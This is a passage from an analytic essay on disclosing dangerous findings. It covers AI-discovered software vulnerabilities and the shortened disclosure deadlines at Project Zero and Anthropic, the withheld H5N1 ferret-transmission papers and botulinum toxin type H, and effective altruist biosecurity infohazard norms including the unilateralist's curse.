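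The kernel developers base their case on their own experience with incoming reports, and they have published no rediscovery rate to compare with the 2017 figures. Still, when three well-meaning people report the same bug in two days, an attacker may well have found it too, and an embargo on such bugs protects very little. Peisach's objection is stronger for bugs that are hard to find even with AI, which are the ones Tarreau wanted an exception for.

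Some evidence suggests that cheap models can recognise flaws first found by expensive ones. Rants of a deranged squirrel reports that the security company Aisle gave eight small models the code containing a flaw that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had publicised, and all eight detected it. However, Aisle had already picked out the right piece of code, and finding that piece among millions of lines is a large part of the work.

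### Anthropic's list of flaws

Anthropic's large-scale search of open-source software shows how much faster flaws can be found than fixed. The company's models include Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided not to release to the general public. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives the following counts for the year to November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
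| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The six outside firms try to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report. They had reviewed only about a sixth of the findings, and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic describes this human checking as the slowest step.

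Only 1,862 of the reports went through the firms, so not all the reported flaws had been confirmed. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers without the same independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Some of these may be false alarms.

Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. They may still patch others, since many of the reports are recent and a patch takes time to write and test. Some reports may describe flaws that don't exist, or real ones that a maintainer reasonably decides not to fix because nobody can reach the affected code. The 12% isn't comparable to the 95.5% of flaws that vendors fixed within Project Zero's deadline, because that figure covers reports whose deadline had passed. A fair comparison would use the share of Anthropic's reports more than, say, 90 days old that now have a patch.

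The number could also make the situation look better than it is, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, even if few users have installed it.

### Proving knowledge without revealing it

The dashboard also addresses the difficulty any finder has in proving that it knows about flaws it keeps secret. If Anthropic says in November that it knows of thousands of serious flaws, outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the flaws, and if it waits until they are fixed to say so, outsiders can't tell whether it knew about them earlier.

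Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, using a standard function called SHA-3-512. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text, or write a second text that produces the same string.

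Anthropic writes down the details of a flaw, computes a hash of them and lists the hash publicly. At first readers see only the hash and a date. After Anthropic has reported the flaw, the list also shows its severity and when Claude found it. Once the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the affected project and the type of flaw, and anyone can hash the details it publishes and compare the result with the original hash. If they match, Anthropic must have had that text when it listed the hash. The list held 7,349 entries on November 2. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, marked as withdrawn, so the company can't hide its mistakes by deleting them.

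A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw was real or serious. It also doesn't prove the date beside it, which comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so an outsider who wants proof of timing needs a saved copy of the list. The method keeps the text secret only if it is hard to guess, because anyone can hash a guess and compare the results.

### Project Zero and Anthropic shorten their deadlines

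In November 2026, three days apart, Project Zero and Anthropic announced that they would give vendors less time. Both cited rediscovery. According to Silvanovich, a flaw reported in 2026 puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported a year earlier because attackers can find and use flaws faster. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more rediscovery as models improve but gives no rate.

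Under its new "Full X" policy, Project Zero publishes each flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out a more flexible system for reports sent on or after January 1, 2027.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days now, 60 from February 2, 2027, and 30 from January 3, 2028 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for other flaws |
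| Vendor releases a patch early | Details still appear at the deadline, unless the vendor asks for them sooner | Full technical details usually appear 30 days after the patch |
| Vendor needs more time | No routine extension, but rare exceptions | 14 more days if the vendor is making progress, or longer for unusually difficult fixes |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Google's separate policy applies | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |

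Project Zero no longer waits 30 days after a patch to publish a flaw's details, because attackers can now use AI to work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Silvanovich calls it a "reasonable, though imperfect" assumption that attacks begin as soon as a patch is released, and argues that the old wait gave people a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic has shortened its wait from 45 days to 30, but still keeps one so that users can update before the full details are published.

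A fixed deadline can mean a longer wait for the full details of a flaw. If a vendor patches a serious flaw ten days after the report, Anthropic would normally publish the full details on day 40, while Project Zero would wait until day 60 under its 60-day rule. But if there is no patch by day 60, Project Zero publishes anyway.

The team chose fixed dates partly because it now finds so many flaws. In some products it used to find a few a year and now finds several a week. Under the old policy, the team and a vendor often exchanged several messages to agree on whether a bug was fixed. The team will still track fixes, but publication no longer depends on them, and both sides can automate the process.

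The two organisations also disagree about severity. Project Zero ignores it when setting deadlines, because a flaw's severity affects how much damage an attacker can do but not how likely an attacker is to find it. That is true, but the amount of damage also matters to anyone deciding whether to publish before a patch exists. Project Zero's approach is easier to defend than it would be for others, because Project Zero reports only flaws of substantial severity.

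Anthropic gives vendors the least time to fix the most serious flaws before disclosure, whereas many people in biosecurity would keep the worst dangers secret the longest. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about how serious a flaw is, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view. A shorter deadline for serious flaws makes sense when it can speed up the repair and someone else may soon find the flaw anyway. If nobody can make a repair, it only lets attackers read about the danger sooner.

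Both policies leave some room for slow repairs. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure or in technical standards that many products share. Project Zero still makes occasional exceptions, but it urges every vendor to plan for sudden disclosure, such as by preparing to switch off the affected feature. It points out that defenders are not guaranteed to find a flaw first.

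Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users while companies were still learning to work faster. They also expected a strict deadline to make them fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others, and warned that vendors that couldn't meet it might stop trying. Project Zero responded by spreading the cuts over 14 months. This helps more with protecting users and keeping vendors from giving up than with the order in which vendors fix flaws, which will remain a problem unless they learn to fix everything quickly.

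Volunteers who maintain open-source software have fewer people to help them. The Linux kernel documentation describes an overload of AI-assisted reports, many of them far too long or based on invented consequences, which maintainers sometimes have to ignore. Anthropic acknowledges that shorter deadlines may add to the pressure on maintainers. It includes a suggested patch where it can, offers some maintainers free use of its models, and tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports.

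Dahlman's objection applies here too. AI has made flaws much easier to find and report but not equally easy to patch, and a shorter embargo doesn't close that gap. Anthropic has already had trouble enforcing its longer deadline. When it announced the change, some of its reports on high- and critical-severity flaws were more than 90 days old and still unpublished, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

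Under both policies, the deadline is counted from the day the finder sends the report. Anthropic says it and the outside firms have confirmed many flaws that they haven't yet had the capacity to report. Those flaws have no deadline, although someone else could find them just as easily as the reported ones.

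## Bird flu papers and a botulinum toxin: two biology results held back

In late 2011, two groups submitted papers on making bird flu more contagious. Biology journals had no embargoes or deadlines like those used in software. Two years later, a California laboratory reported a new form of botulinum toxin. In both cases, someone decided to tell readers about the danger but withhold the details needed to reproduce the result. The influenza details were published about six months later. The toxin's genetic sequence stayed secret for more than a year after the announcement, although the toxin was probably less dangerous than the modified flu.

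### The influenza papers

H5N1 influenza, known as bird flu, rarely infects people or spreads between them, but it often kills those it infects. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2012). Nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread easily from person to person.

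The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded research by two groups, one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the other by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Working independently and with different methods, both groups produced modified bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a stand-in for people. Kawaoka's virus did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Nobody knows how either virus would behave in people.

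The results were useful because they showed that a pandemic of this kind was possible and might help health officials watch wild viruses for similar changes. But a scientific paper is supposed to contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work, so a hostile reader could try to repeat it too. The NIH, which had funded both projects, didn't realise that the results could be misused until the groups submitted their papers, Kawaoka's to Nature and Fouchier's to Science.

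The US government then consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts on research that could be misused. The board concluded that full publication would do more harm than good. It recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone reproduce the viruses. Its chair, Paul Keim, disliked scaring people but said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* that "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous".

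The advice was not binding, but both groups reluctantly accepted it. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the journals would consider it only if the influenza researchers and health officials who needed the full details had some way to get them. The board also wanted this kind of tiered access, and the government began looking for a way to provide it. Thirty-six leading influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days, and later extended the pause.

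### Why selective sharing failed

Somebody would have had to store the details and decide which scientists qualified, including those who entered the field later. Gottron and Shea also ask what would happen when a recipient wanted to publish research that built on the secret part, and what penalty would deter a leak. The system would also have had to work across borders, because many of the people who needed the information worked in countries where bird flu was circulating.

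Export law made it harder to share the work with the scientists best placed to assess it. Controls on weapons technology cover information as well as equipment, but they exempt basic research as long as researchers share it openly. According to NPR's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), the two groups lost that exemption when they agreed to limit who could see their results. When the board later met to reconsider, the US and Dutch governments had to issue special licences before foreign experts could read the revised papers, and the experts had to return their copies afterwards.

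In February 2012 a group of experts convened by the WHO favoured publishing both papers in full. *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (The Poultry Site, 2012) reports that the group considered redaction but judged it not viable for these papers because nobody could set up a sharing system quickly enough. Redaction might also have damaged the exchange of virus samples. Countries supply samples under an international agreement that promises them a share of the research's benefits, and some might have stopped if they could not see the results.

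The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that officials had said it would not be possible to share the details with "only some people and not others". In its own later account, the board said more mildly that the government had not yet found a suitable system but was still looking. Either way, members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

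NSABB's members also had new information. Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers, and one of them explained that the modified virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air. Members saw unpublished data on the virus in the wild and heard a classified security briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarifications.

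The majority thought that neither revised paper would soon enable anyone to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They expected the details to help health officials monitor wild viruses, and feared that withholding them would harm international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse in the near term, and they doubted that existing surveillance was good enough for the details to be of much use. The board later acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

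Both the evidence and the available choices had changed by the time the board reversed its advice, so the reversal doesn't mean the original advice was mistaken. The board didn't say how much each change had mattered. Imperiale called the lack of any way to share results selectively a major factor, according to *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, an article from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. Even the members who voted to publish expected that there would soon be other results that only selected people should see, and the whole board agreed that a system for sharing them was critically needed.

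The US government accepted the new advice in April, and Nature published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2. Fouchier's paper took longer because the Dutch government kept its export restrictions in place, and Science published it on June 22. Nature's editors said they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to them in future, while Science's editors supported an international system for sharing sensitive results with those who needed them.

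### Advice from computer security

*Science* also asked what biologists could learn from people in computer security, who had argued about disclosure for decades. In *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research*, published in the same issue as Fouchier's paper, Schneier doubted that either redaction or national controls would keep such work secret for long.

Schneier thought that leaving out the details was weak protection, because other researchers can reproduce a result much more easily once they know it is possible. He suspected that this was even truer in virology than in computer security. Laboratories also keep their data on networked computers, so a determined attacker can probably get the details even if no journal prints them. Work that only a leading institute can do today will become easier as technology improves. And if one country bans a paper, a journal in another country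 can publish it.

Schneier based the last point on the history of cryptography, the study of codes. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the US National Security Agency tried to control the field by denying funding and classifying results. Some of the research moved to Europe and Asia, and the agency eventually gave up on classifying it.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) note in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that Fouchier had described his work at a conference in Malta before the board reviewed the bird flu papers. Two groups had independently reached the same general result, which would count as rediscovery in software. Lewis and colleagues add that a public fight over censorship can itself create the kind of attention hazard Bostrom described.

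Schneier's argument shows that secrets leak, but delaying a leak may still be useful. Schneier wrote that what is impossible today will be a doctoral thesis in 20 years. If so, keeping a dangerous method from amateurs for even ten years could give defenders considerable time to prepare. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how they use it. Schneier declined to judge the value or danger of any particular biological result, and acknowledged that a weakness in every person is worse than one in every copy of Windows.

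Schneier asked whether virologists could work with vaccine developers so that a vaccine was ready when the results came out. This would be coordinated disclosure with a vaccine in place of a patch. Readers of his blog immediately objected, as Kaufman later did, that biology has no vendor and its fixes can take years. One reader, Henning Makholm, added that developing a treatment takes wide international collaboration, and doubted that anyone could keep the results secret for that long.

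### What the US government could and could not stop

The dispute showed how late the government had noticed the problem. In March 2012, just before the board's second meeting, it released a policy meant to catch such research earlier. The policy covered seven types of experiment on a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and required federal agencies to look for them among the projects they funded. When an agency found one, it had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk, which could include deciding in advance how to communicate the results. If the plan was not enough, the agency could classify the work, end the funding or ask the researchers to redact their paper. In its first review, the NIH identified ten projects of concern, seven of them on influenza.

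The policy gave the government no power over journals and did not cover privately funded research. A 1985 directive still set the general rule that basic research should remain unrestricted, and that the government should classify it in the rare cases where restriction was necessary. A further policy, due to take effect in September 2015, required institutions receiving federal funds to identify and regulate such research themselves.

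These rules moved the decision closer to the start of a project, when changing course is easier. They were less useful when nobody had set out to create or study the danger, as in the botulinum toxin case, which began with a sick baby.

### The toxin called type H

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. It paralyses people by stopping nerves from signalling to muscles. Doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins, which contain antibodies that neutralise the toxin. Scientists have traditionally classified the toxin by which antitoxin works against it. They knew of seven types, A to G, and had found the last in 1970.

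In October 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health, led by Stephen Arnon, reported an eighth type of botulinum toxin, which they named type H, in bacteria from an infant with botulism. In tests on mice, none of the seven standard antitoxins protected against the bacteria's toxin. The researchers asked to leave the toxin's genetic sequence out of their papers so that nobody could use it to make the toxin before an antitoxin existed. The Journal of Infectious Diseases agreed and waived its rule that authors must place such sequences in a public database.

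David Hooper, one of the journal's editors, said in CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* that the researchers planned to publish the sequence after someone had developed an antitoxin. He could not say when that would be.

Several people who had worked on the influenza papers welcomed the decision. In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), including Keim and Imperiale, praised it as responsible and hoped it would set a precedent. But they also asked how other scientists would confirm the finding and develop antidotes, who would count as a responsible scientist, and whether the secrecy had a time limit.

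One of the journal's outside reviewers had already suggested waiting a year or two, until countermeasures existed, and then publishing everything, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014). The reviewer agreed that the sequence was too risky to release immediately, but thought that a paper without it had "little value" for medicine or defence.

The journal's editorial gave the impression that the US government had approved the arrangement. George Korch of the federal health department denied this in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (2014). He explained that officials had spoken with Arnon but had never seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The California department also withdrew its earlier statement that federal agencies had asked for secrecy.

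Federal officials did want a sample of the bacteria so they could test the antitoxins in the national stockpile. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, first asked for one in 2011. Officials from several agencies repeated the request at a meeting in May 2012. That September, Michael Kurilla of the NIH wrote to Arnon that if the talks failed again, Kurilla would "simply declare defeat" on what might be a serious gap in the country's defences. The CDC received the bacteria in January 2014, three months after the papers were published.

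Other laboratories did not receive the sequence. Andreas Rummel, a botulinum researcher at Hannover Medical School, asked for it repeatedly. According to Rummel, Arnon replied by suggesting a Google search for Iran and botulinum toxin, apparently out of concern that Iranian scientists might use the information to make a weapon. Rummel argued that even part of the sequence would have helped hospitals recognise patients poisoned by the new toxin, and he doubted that the full sequence would be much use to a weapon maker.

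To prevent a leak, Arnon's team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its hard drives, where hackers might find it. Arnon also warned the journal that anyone could request the sequence under California's public records law. These were sensible responses to the kind of weakness Schneier had described, but they did not establish whether the country had a working antitoxin.

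### An existing antitoxin works

Within a year of receiving the bacteria, the CDC found that the antitoxin already in the national stockpile neutralised the toxin in mice. Tests on nerve cells gave the same result.

Robert Tauxe of the CDC explained the result in NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) by comparing the toxin to a pocketknife with scissors. The scissors damage a protein in the nerve cell, and the immune system recognises the toxin mainly by the handle. In the new toxin, the scissors resembled type F's, but the handle was very similar to type A's, so antibodies against type A could stop it.

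The original tests had been hard to interpret because the bacteria also produced ordinary type B toxin, so an antitoxin against only one of the two toxins left the mice exposed to the other. The stockpiled product contains antibodies against both. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military antitoxin, which may have been weaker, but called this a guess.

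At least one outside expert had suspected the answer without access to the bacteria or the sequence. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had asked for the material to check the claim and been refused. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, Johnson (2014) pointed out how hard it is to separate the effects of two toxins in the same mouse, and argued that the published results suggested a hybrid of types A and F.

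Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014. They knew of the CDC's early results, and Maslanka said that a working antitoxin had made the sequence less risky to release. The full study by the CDC and the University of Wisconsin appeared in June 2015.

In a commentary accompanying it, Keim still approved of keeping the sequence out of the original papers, but thought other laboratories could have received the bacteria sooner, perhaps even before publication. The California team could also have shared the sequence under confidentiality agreements. Instead, other scientists had to work out the sequence again. Keim called it unethical to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives when public health was at stake. To prevent this, Keim suggested that a neutral third party manage access to sensitive data, or that the secrecy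 expire on a set date.

The California department replied that it did not usually find things that mattered to national security, and that it had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat. That is a reasonable explanation for not publishing the sequence at once, but a poor one for keeping the bacteria from the CDC for more than two years. Protecting the public from a published sequence did not require that delay, because federal rules already allowed approved laboratories to hold dangerous organisms, and the CDC eventually received the bacteria under those rules.

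Lewis and colleagues argue that the secrecy may even have increased the risk, because it limited how many groups could work on a treatment. The stockpiled antitoxin turned out to work against the toxin, but if it hadn't, the CDC would have lost two years in which it could have confirmed the problem and helped develop a replacement.

### An embargo with nobody to end it

The toxin case resembles an embargo that ends with a fix, except that the public announcement came too early. In October 2013, the public learned of a toxin that supposedly had no antidote, while the CDC, the closest equivalent to a vendor, was still waiting for the means to check that claim.

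Arnon's team would release the sequence once an antitoxin worked, but other laboratories could not show that one already did without the material the team was withholding. The team therefore controlled the evidence that could have ended the secrecy, and it faced no deadline.

Keim's expiry date would have put deadline pressure on the finder instead of the vendor, but on its own it could have forced the release of the sequence while people were still defenceless. A neutral third party would have been the better safeguard, because it could have immediately given the CDC what it needed and kept the sequence from everyone else for as long as necessary.

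It is hard to say what would have counted as a fix in the case of the influenza papers. In its November 2012 report, the board suggested that it might be right to delay some results until countermeasures were tested and widely available. Existing vaccines worked against Kawaoka's virus in the laboratory, but the board considered the countermeasures then available inadequate for a widespread H5N1 emergency. Waiting until the world was ready for an influenza pandemic might have meant keeping the results secret for decades.

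A similar virus could also have evolved in the wild. The changes that Fouchier's group identified had each already appeared in wild viruses, though not all together. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors" in this case, since withholding the details could leave health officials less able to anticipate a natural pandemic. This favours disclosure only if officials can use the details, which the six dissenters doubted.

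The possible harm also differed greatly. Lewis and colleagues think the toxin could at worst become a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, because even states have struggled to spread such poisons widely. A contagious influenza virus could spread by itself. The general case for silence, which concerns catastrophic dangers with no fix in sight, therefore applies much more strongly to the influenza papers than to the toxin.

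Yet the toxin's details stayed secret longer, largely because one laboratory could withhold them by itself. Restricting the influenza papers would have required two governments, two journals and researchers around the world to agree on who could read them. Biologists first made this kind of tiered access work in 2025, when they used it for flaws in DNA-order screening.

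## The case for silence in effective altruist biosecurity, and its critics

The influenza and toxin disputes were each about a result that somebody already had. Effective altruists who work on biosecurity are also careful about what people discuss and look for in the first place. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, by Chris Bakerlee and Tessa Alexanian, gives a detailed public account of their reasons. Bakerlee worked on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the movement's work in the field, and Alexanian ran introductory sessions for people entering the field. Will Saunter adapted the May 2024 version for a course at BlueDot Impact, a training organisation.

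Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote their guidance for newcomers in reading groups and describe it as unfinished and unofficial. They ask people not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm, to stick to well-known historical cases where they can, and to consult others, ideally someone senior, before publishing anything, even a blog post. A group that needs a frightening scenario can imagine a virus that spreads like measles and kills 99% of its victims, as long as nobody speculates about how it would work. People can safely mention that some DNA companies don't screen their orders properly, but they shouldn't list the companies.

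### Dangers without a patch

One argument for these rules is that, as Kaufman wrote in 2023, a biological weakness is usually much harder to fix than a software flaw.

That is true of many pathogens, but people in biosecurity also worry about weaknesses that someone can fix. In 2006 Guardian journalists ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA, which exposed a weakness in the checks at DNA companies. The companies could tighten those checks, and Bakerlee and Alexanian think the disclosure probably did more good than harm. They are also fairly relaxed about published tests of whether AI models help people misuse biology. Such tests can lead a developer to change its model, and they have mostly measured how much models help with known methods.

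The argument also requires the finder to know that no fix exists. The discoverers of the botulinum toxin were wrong about that, and their secrecy made the mistake harder to correct. Bakerlee and Alexanian do allow telling a few people who could develop countermeasures, and doing so would have settled much sooner whether the toxin had a fix.

### What al-Qaeda learned from its enemies

A warning may also give attackers an idea they didn't have. The usual evidence is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, sent to the group's military chief on April 15, 1999. A journalist found it on a computer bought in Kabul after the American invasion. Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons, and wrote that al-Qaeda "only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention" to how simple they were to make. The group began its own programme the following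 month.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* suggests that Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and described what the same amount of anthrax could do to Washington.

The message is good evidence that public alarm can attract the wrong audience, but weaker evidence that it created al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced that interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. According to *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025), the group also paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan during the 1990s. Zawahiri may have been right about how al-Qaeda came to consider biological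 weapons, but the group was already looking for comparable weapons.

According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the programme didn't get far. It started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the Pakistani microbiologist al-Qaeda recruited could not obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease. Zawahiri replaced him, but the group had to abandon its laboratory when American-led forces entered Afghanistan in late 2001. Harmouch considers the effort far more advanced and writes that al-Qaeda did obtain anthrax strains. The two accounts are compatible, because the microbiologist's successor could have isolated a dangerous strain from infected cattle in Afghanistan. The Center mentions that possibility but doesn't say whether it happened.

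Cohen's demonstration contained no technical secret. Lewis and colleagues give a similar example from between the world wars, when Japan inferred from an international ban on biological weapons that Western powers thought such weapons worked, and developed its own. If these cases support silence, it is mainly silence about the general idea that biological weapons are powerful and easy to make. Effective altruists themselves spread part of that idea whenever they argue in public that engineered pandemics are among the worst threats to humanity.

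It is also too late to hide the general idea. Harmouch notes that al-Qaeda has published commentary on how COVID-19 ruined economies and immobilized armies. The attention argument is much stronger for a specific idea that few people have had, and al-Qaeda's commentary isn't evidence either way about that case.

### Defences that work against many threats

Bakerlee and Alexanian doubt that defenders often need to know the specific idea for an attack. Cleaner indoor air, better protective equipment, vaccines that manufacturers can quickly adapt, and systems that monitor wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material would help against a wide range of pathogens. They say they worked out their own priorities mostly from past weapons programmes and published experiments, without having to invent new threats.

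Sometimes a specific finding does change what defenders work on. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mice reported that a modified mousepox virus killed even vaccinated animals. According to Lewis and colleagues, some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not stop an altered smallpox virus, and it prompted work on drugs. Others thought the researchers should never have published it.

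Broad defences can also be expensive. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a stockpile of powered respirators for 1% of the world's population. At $500 each, 80 million respirators would cost $40 billion. They last about five years, so replacing them would cost roughly $8 billion a year, excluding storage, and a finance minister would want to know what threat justified that spending.

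A commenter replied that advocates should give the least hazardous justification that works. Natural pandemics justify stockpiling basic equipment, and the risk of a laboratory accident justifies developing better equipment. This answer works when the milder threat justifies the whole cost. When only an undisclosed threat would justify it, the advocate either asks officials for billions without disclosing the reason or gives them a reason that doesn't support the request.

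### Ten years added to twenty

Bakerlee and Alexanian also argue that revealing a threat early gives people more time to use it. They imagine a new weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If nobody mentions it, other people will rediscover it and discuss it widely in ten years, which leaves 20 years of exposure. If someone publicises it today, the exposure lasts all 30 years. If risk grows in proportion to time, publicising the design therefore increases the risk from it by half.

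They then say that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk of a catastrophe, which is a mistake. The design accounted for 5% of the risk, so increasing its contribution by half raises the total risk by 2.5%, not by 2.5 percentage points. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe over the 30 years was 10%. The design contributed 0.5 percentage points of that, and early publication adds another 0.25, for a total of 10.25%. The increase is a tenth of the figure in the guidance, though it could still be a terrible result of one blog post.

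The authors call the example contrived, and it omits any defence against the weapon. Adding a defence changes the result, as these variations show.

| Assumption | Exposure if the design is public now | Exposure if it is public in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever finds a defence | 30 years | 20 years |
| A defence takes 25 years, and work starts when the design becomes public | 25 years | 20 years |
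| A defence takes 5 years, and work starts when the design becomes public | 5 years | 5 years |
| A defence takes 12 years, and a few trusted people start now | 12 years | 2 years |

If a defence takes five years and nobody works on it until the design is public, silence delays the danger without shortening it. Silence helps most when a few people use the time to prepare. Open work may go faster than secret work, but in the last row, open work would have to take two years instead of 12 to match the result of silence.

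All four rows assume that no attacker discovers the design during the ten years of silence. If a state weapons programme already has it, people are exposed from the start, and silence mainly keeps defenders from preparing.

Ten years is also a guess. In support of long delays, Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that Charles Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Alfred Russel Wallace did. But other ideas occur to several people at once. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and he correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. Researchers have measured rediscovery in software, where it can now take days, but there is no comparable figure for biology. Without one, nobody can say how much time silence usually gains.

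### The unilateralist's curse

One person can reveal a danger even if everyone else who knows about it keeps quiet. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this will happen too often even if everyone means well.

Suppose ten people know something that nobody should publish, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. For N people who each have a probability p of publishing, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The person most optimistic about publishing decides the outcome, and in a larger group that person's estimate is likely to be further from the truth.

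The calculation assumes that the ten people make their mistakes independently. If they had all learned from the same teacher and were always wrong together, the chance of publication would be only 10%. Most real groups fall between these two cases.

The same problem arises at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less than their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate a similar correction for people who can each act alone. In their example, the only person able to act should do so whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people can act, each should wait until the estimate is one standard deviation above zero, which is the typical size of an error in the model.

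They also suggest taking a vote or deferring to an existing institution. If the ten people in the earlier example voted, the chance that six or more would wrongly favour publication is about one in 7,000. This result also depends on their errors being independent. If all ten always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, as often as any one of them.

The same arithmetic can also support disclosure. Suppose the information should be disclosed, but any one of ten people can block it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 65%. Bakerlee and Alexanian's advice to consult others is sensible, but giving everyone consulted a veto would create this problem.

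Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that consulting people about dangerous information also reveals some of it to them. They concede that it isn't clear whether history would have gone better if everyone had deferred to the group. For example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among colleagues with access to the papers.

A critical post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes that concession much further. It argues that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, such as loyalty and fear of losing their jobs, and that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to the specific harm it would do. In biosecurity, however, people may be trying to avoid describing the specific harm.

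Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives a more useful test, which is whether a later stage will catch a mistake. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite hints of side effects, because later trials are designed to catch them. The curse matters most when later stages will miss the mistake, as with new technologies, weak regulation and rare disasters. Armstrong's examples include the influenza experiments, which researchers defended by citing ordinary reviews that were not designed for a possible pandemic.

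### Horsepox

A few years after the influenza dispute, another experiment appeared to fit the description. In 2016 David Evans's team at the University of Alberta recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. Tonix, a pharmaceutical company, funded the work hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). Two journals rejected the paper before PLOS One published it in January 2018.

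In *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), Gregory Lewis, a doctor and biosecurity researcher, asked whether the synthesis was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He worried about a world in which one scientist in 100 pursues work that should be left alone. If 100 teams each had a 1% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. Journals can create the same problem, because a paper needs only one journal to accept it.

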